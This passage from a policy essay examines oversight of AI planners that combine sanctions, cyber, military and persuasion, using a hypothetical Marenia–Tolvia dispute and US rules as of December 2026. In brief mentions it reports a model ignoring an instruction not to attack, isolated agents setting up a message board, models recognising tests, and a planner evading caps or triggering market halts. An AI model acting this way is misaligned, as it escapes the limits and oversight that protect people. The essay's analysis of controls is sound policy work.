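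Careful review needs fewer people than its critics suggest. Even at the pace of the American strikes on Iran, about one every four minutes, five reviewers on duty around the clock could each have spent 20 minutes per target. Actions that cross between domains would be much rarer than strikes. Delay is a bigger drawback than staffing. A 20-minute review may take too long if the target is a missile launcher on a truck, which can drive away, but not if it is a building.

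Delay matters most in defence, because malicious software keeps spreading through a bank's network while someone approves a response. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 national security practitioners by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. When asked about shortfalls in defending against AI threats, 59% named speed of response, the most common answer. Yet the respondents' top military risk was that AI would speed up decisions beyond human command.

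A government can partly satisfy both concerns by setting different rules for its own systems and other people's. Marenia could let software disconnect Marenian computers immediately but require approval before it acts on Tolvia's. This would not help if the only effective defence were to disable the attacker's machines.

Approval also has to cover the whole plan, because one part of a joint plan can be useless without the rest. The cabinet would need to decide on both the sanctions and the cyber operation before either began, and to agree on milder sanctions as a fallback.

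Even then, the rule would miss many effects because it covers only changes of tools. A naval blockade stays within the kinetic domain, so no one would have to approve its effect on the price of bread.

### Smaller budgets and fewer tools

A government can also limit how much each system may do. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper by Jackson (2026), lists several ways to do this with AI agents. Their owners can restrict which systems an agent may enter, log each action under the agent's identity, watch for behaviour that does not fit its job, and install an off switch. They can also cap its speed. If a purchasing agent mistakenly starts to order a part thousands of times, a limit on orders per hour keeps the mistake small.

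The sanctions example suggests that modest limits can have only small drawbacks. Suppose the cabinet caps the strength of both the sanctions and the cyber pressure, and the planner, which still does not account for the neighbour's grain, sets both at the maximum allowed.

| Cap on each measure | Benefit to Marenia | Harm to the neighbour | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (planner chooses 4) | 16 | 16 | 0 |
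| 3 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 6 |

A cap of 3 reduces Marenia's benefit by one unit and the neighbour's harm by seven, because a planner without a cap increases each measure until a little more would add almost no benefit, while the harm it ignores is still growing. The same reasoning applies to any smooth objective that omits a harm, so a government can gain from a cap even if it does not know exactly what its objective leaves out.

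The result assumes that the planner cannot get around the cap. With sanctions and hacking limited, it might turn to the blockade instead. A single limit on total pressure would prevent that, but someone would have to decide how to weigh different kinds of pressure against each other, such as frozen accounts against warships.

Limits written into an agent's instructions are weaker than limits in the software around it. Claude Mythos 5 sometimes ignored an explicit instruction not to attack, while external loss limits stopped the crashes in Wang and Saxena's simulated market. External limits can fail too, as OpenAI found when its supposedly isolated agents set up a message board.

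In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump told national security agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system they depend on, or substantially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. An army has good reason to insist on this in wartime, but it also means that the company that built the system cannot disable it if the government's own controls fail.

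In the example, Marenia would lose only a sixteenth of its benefit by accepting a cap of 3 on its planner. Tolvia would therefore gain little by refusing a cap, though hawks may argue that it will refuse anyway. This doesn't hold when a slight advantage decides the outcome, such as when each side is trying to find the other's missiles first.

### Testing the combination

Testing Marenia's sanctions software and its hacking agent separately would not show how the two together affect the neighbour. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, Reddie, Stephenson and Lim recommend testing systems as people use them, including under stress and against opponents, instead of models in isolation.

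Ten options in each of the four domains allow 10,000 plans, but testers can cover every pair of options from different domains with only 100 well-chosen plans, because each plan covers six pairs. Engineers use this method to test software. Richard Kuhn and colleagues at NIST, the American standards agency, found in 2004 that one setting or a pair of settings was enough to trigger 70% to 97% of the faults in the four kinds of software they compared. Testing pairs can miss effects that depend on three options together, and a society may have more of these than a web browser does. The plan to win over the member of Tolvia's parliament, for instance, got most of its effect from the third measure.

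Testing in a simulation can also miss errors that the simulation shares with the planner. If both contain the same error about how banks affect cranes, the plan will pass. The testers therefore need their own data and view of Tolvia, which is an argument for an independent body. IST's respondents agreed that the US government lacks a dedicated, independent capacity of this kind.

Trump's memorandum gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods, and called for plans for a national security AI test range. Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* that this brings testing inside the security agencies. The Biden administration had sent testing through a civilian standards body. Testers inside the agencies can see classified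 plans, but they work for the people who want to use the systems being tested.

Tests will miss some problems, especially since newer models often recognise when they are being tested, so someone also has to monitor the system in use. Practitioners are not confident that this will work. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked them whether operators could detect an agent exceeding its limits, intervene and restore safe behaviour, 48% said it depended entirely on implementation and 26% thought it difficult or impossible. They answered before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so more may be pessimistic now.

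Monitoring combined effects with the pooled alarm requires one office that can see data from all four domains, and a government could easily use that office against its critics. In the IST survey, 52% wanted to rule out AI in mass surveillance. Agencies could share only weekly counts and withhold names, but the office would then have to ask them who was behind a campaign.

### Promises and hotlines

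All the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have publicly supported human control over nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Their promises differ in ways that could matter in a crisis.

- The United States promised in May 2026 to keep a person "in the loop" for both informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. Britain and France made a similar joint promise with it in 2022.
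- China agreed with the United States in 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which on its face leaves out the warnings and advice that lead to that decision.
- Russia says that human judgement plays a decisive role, but opposes putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not clearly define them.
- India says that nuclear decisions will remain under human control, and Pakistan supports the principle and urges other nuclear-armed states to endorse it.

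*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2025) points out that states have not defined which actions must remain under human oversight. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* says that, at a minimum, leaders must know when AI produced an assessment, be able to question its assumptions and confidence, and have the authority and time to ignore it. The time requirement is the hardest to meet, because an AI planner that speeds up a crisis leaves leaders on both sides less time to decide.

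Governments cannot easily verify each other's promises to limit military AI, since software that launches missiles and software that advises a general may look the same from outside. A state still has reason to keep a ban on automated nuclear launch even if its rival does not, because a software fault that fired its missiles would put it in danger whatever the rival did. But a state that keeps a promise to plan more slowly, or to keep cyberattacks separate from bombing, could lose to one that cheats. This may be why governments have found it easier to promise not to automate nuclear launch.

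Wider agreements have attracted less support. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* describes a February 2026 summit in Spain where governments considered a non-binding commitment to human oversight, risk assessment and testing of military AI. India and China have not endorsed the declarations from this series of summits, according to SIPRI (2026).

Hotlines require much less trust. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their messages travelled. In June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were only going to investigate.

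Such a message can help even if the other side partly doubts it. Suppose Tolvia's analysts have seen the four warning signs and put the chance of an attack at 45%, just above the 40% at which Tolvia would strike first. Marenia then calls to say it only wants the toll removed. An attacker might say the same, but if Marenia is twice as likely to make the call when it is not about to attack as when it is, the estimate falls to 29%.

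The hotline is useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Two fast planners could also do a great deal of damage before officials found an interpreter. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* therefore suggests technical talks on automated "firebreaks". Marenia and Tolvia could agree that both planners will pause for an hour after the first shot, but each country would have to trust that the other's planner had stopped.

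### Room to fail

Resilience means limiting the damage when everything else has failed. Jackson argues for it using the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", which holds that in a complex system whose parts depend tightly on one another, some failures will combine in ways nobody foresaw, whatever safety devices designers add. He recommends slack, such as alternative communications, the ability to run infrastructure by hand, and data centres that can shut off one customer's misbehaving AI without disconnecting everyone else.

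A backup way of working can keep a company operating when its usual systems fail. Enercon's turbines kept turning without their satellite link, and Maersk's employees moved most of its cargo by hand. But a company must pay to maintain a backup it hopes never to use, and train people in it. Without that spending, employees may have a written manual procedure that they can't carry out when they need it.

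Jackson adds that resilience can be a competitive advantage, because a country that adopts advanced AI later but suffers fewer accidents may overtake the leader. In his example, the follower's accident costs are 5% lower than the leader's. The size of this advantage depends on how high those costs are. If AI brings each country gains of 100 a year and accidents cost the leader 90 of that, the follower makes up a three-year delay in less than seven years, but if accidents cost the leader only 10, it takes 540 years. The argument is therefore strong only if AI accidents consume most of the gains.

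A country outside the dispute may end up paying for spare capacity. If Tolvia's landlocked neighbour stored enough grain to halve its own losses, Marenia's uncapped plan would have a net value of 8 instead of 0, before subtracting the cost of the grain, which the neighbour would pay.

The best-studied fallback is the market circuit breaker, which stops trading when prices fall too far. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index normally halts share trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall halts it again, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. A halt gives people time to check a story such as the false tweet about the White House. Critics worry about a "magnet effect", in which traders who expect a halt sell early to avoid being trapped, and their selling triggers the halt.

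This effect seems to have occurred in China in January 2016. A new circuit breaker paused trading when prices fell 5% and closed the market for the rest of the day when they fell 7%. On two of the system's first four days, prices hit the 7% limit within minutes of the market reopening, and regulators then suspended the system. The American circuit breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, and a working group of exchanges and financial firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. The group's members had helped run the system they were judging, but trading resumed each time without reaching the next limit.

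Theory gives some support to both sides. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov and colleagues model a market in which a circuit breaker narrows the daily price range but makes prices more volatile and a halt more likely. Design probably explains part of the difference between the outcomes in China and America. The gap between China's limits was two percentage points, compared with six in America, so after the first halt in China everyone could see that a slight further fall would lock them in until the next day.

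There is little evidence on how AI traders behave as prices near the limit that triggers a trading halt. They could estimate the chance of a halt faster than people can, which might strengthen the magnet effect, where traders rush to trade before a halt and push prices towards the limit. An AI planner could also trigger a halt deliberately, since a rival's companies can't raise money in a closed market.

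### The rules in December 2026

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a looser standard than many people think. As CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained of the earlier version, the directive neither bans such weapons nor requires a person in the loop. Many of them must go through a demanding review by senior officials, but others, including cyber weapons, are exempt. The 2023 version kept the cyber exemption.

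Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a new version within 90 days, but none seems to have become public by early December. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is building a command to use such weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that it will bring together the military's drone programmes and that officials want it to begin operating by October 2027. In July, a Senate committee approved a ban on AI in decisions to launch or detonate nuclear weapons, but left out a proposed ban on its use in nuclear targeting.

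| Rule | Force | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding on the US military | Review and design of autonomous weapons | Cyber weapons, sanctions, persuasion |
| June 2026 memorandum | Binding on US security agencies | Testing, control and accountability for AI | Detailed limits on autonomous weapons |
| UN resolutions on military AI | Not binding | Affirm that international law applies and invite discussion | Inspection and enforcement |
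| EU AI Act | Binding law | Mostly civilian AI | AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Voluntary | AI companies' internal controls | What governments do with the models |

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

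None of these rules requires anyone to assess the combined effects of economic, cyber, kinetic and social actions. Older laws have the same gap. The law of armed conflict, for example, requires a commander to weigh the civilian harm from an attack against its military advantage, but the test applies to each attack separately and leaves out the harm from sanctions that have already left hospitals without medicine. Marenia's plan could pass a separate legal review in every ministry and still ruin the neighbour.

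Software that only recommends actions is also hard to classify. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. That would bring more of a system like Maven under review, but a planner that also recommended sanctions would still fall partly outside that review. Nguyen raises the deeper problem that nobody has settled whether AI companies, the president, the courts or Congress should set the limits, though he favours Congress.

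### Three sets of recommendations

RAND, the Federation of American Scientists and IST would all welcome better testing, but their approaches differ. Jackson concentrates on what happens after deployment and gives tasks to everyone from individuals, who might keep some money out of an AI agent's reach, to national governments. His approach works even if a rival refuses every agreement. But it depends on thousands of separate decisions, and a company may not pay for protection if a careless supplier could still cause it to fail.

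The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends building government expertise first, then adding layers of protection before and after deployment. Military decision support and cyber operations would need stricter approval as the risk rises, with independent review and records of what the system did. The federation accepts the need for resilience but warns that it "should not excuse preventable upstream risks". This proposal comes closest to addressing joint planning, because the federation traces AI risk to interactions between tools, institutions and infrastructure and asks agencies to coordinate across domains. It is also the most demanding for a government short of technical staff.

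Most respondents to IST's survey favoured fixed prohibitions. 96% said that a person must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, 67% supported a ban on autonomous cyber operations and 65% supported a ban on autonomous escalation. Fixed bans are easier to explain and check than a calculation of risk, and they suit a group that disagreed widely about how much risk is acceptable. However, these are opinions from a small, mostly American sample, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, supported the survey.

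A ban on autonomous escalation would also be hard to apply to a joint planner. Marenia's planner might tighten sanctions slightly, slow a few more cranes and move one ship closer to the port, none of which looks like escalation to the official who approves it. The ban would work only if someone compared the whole campaign with its state a month earlier.
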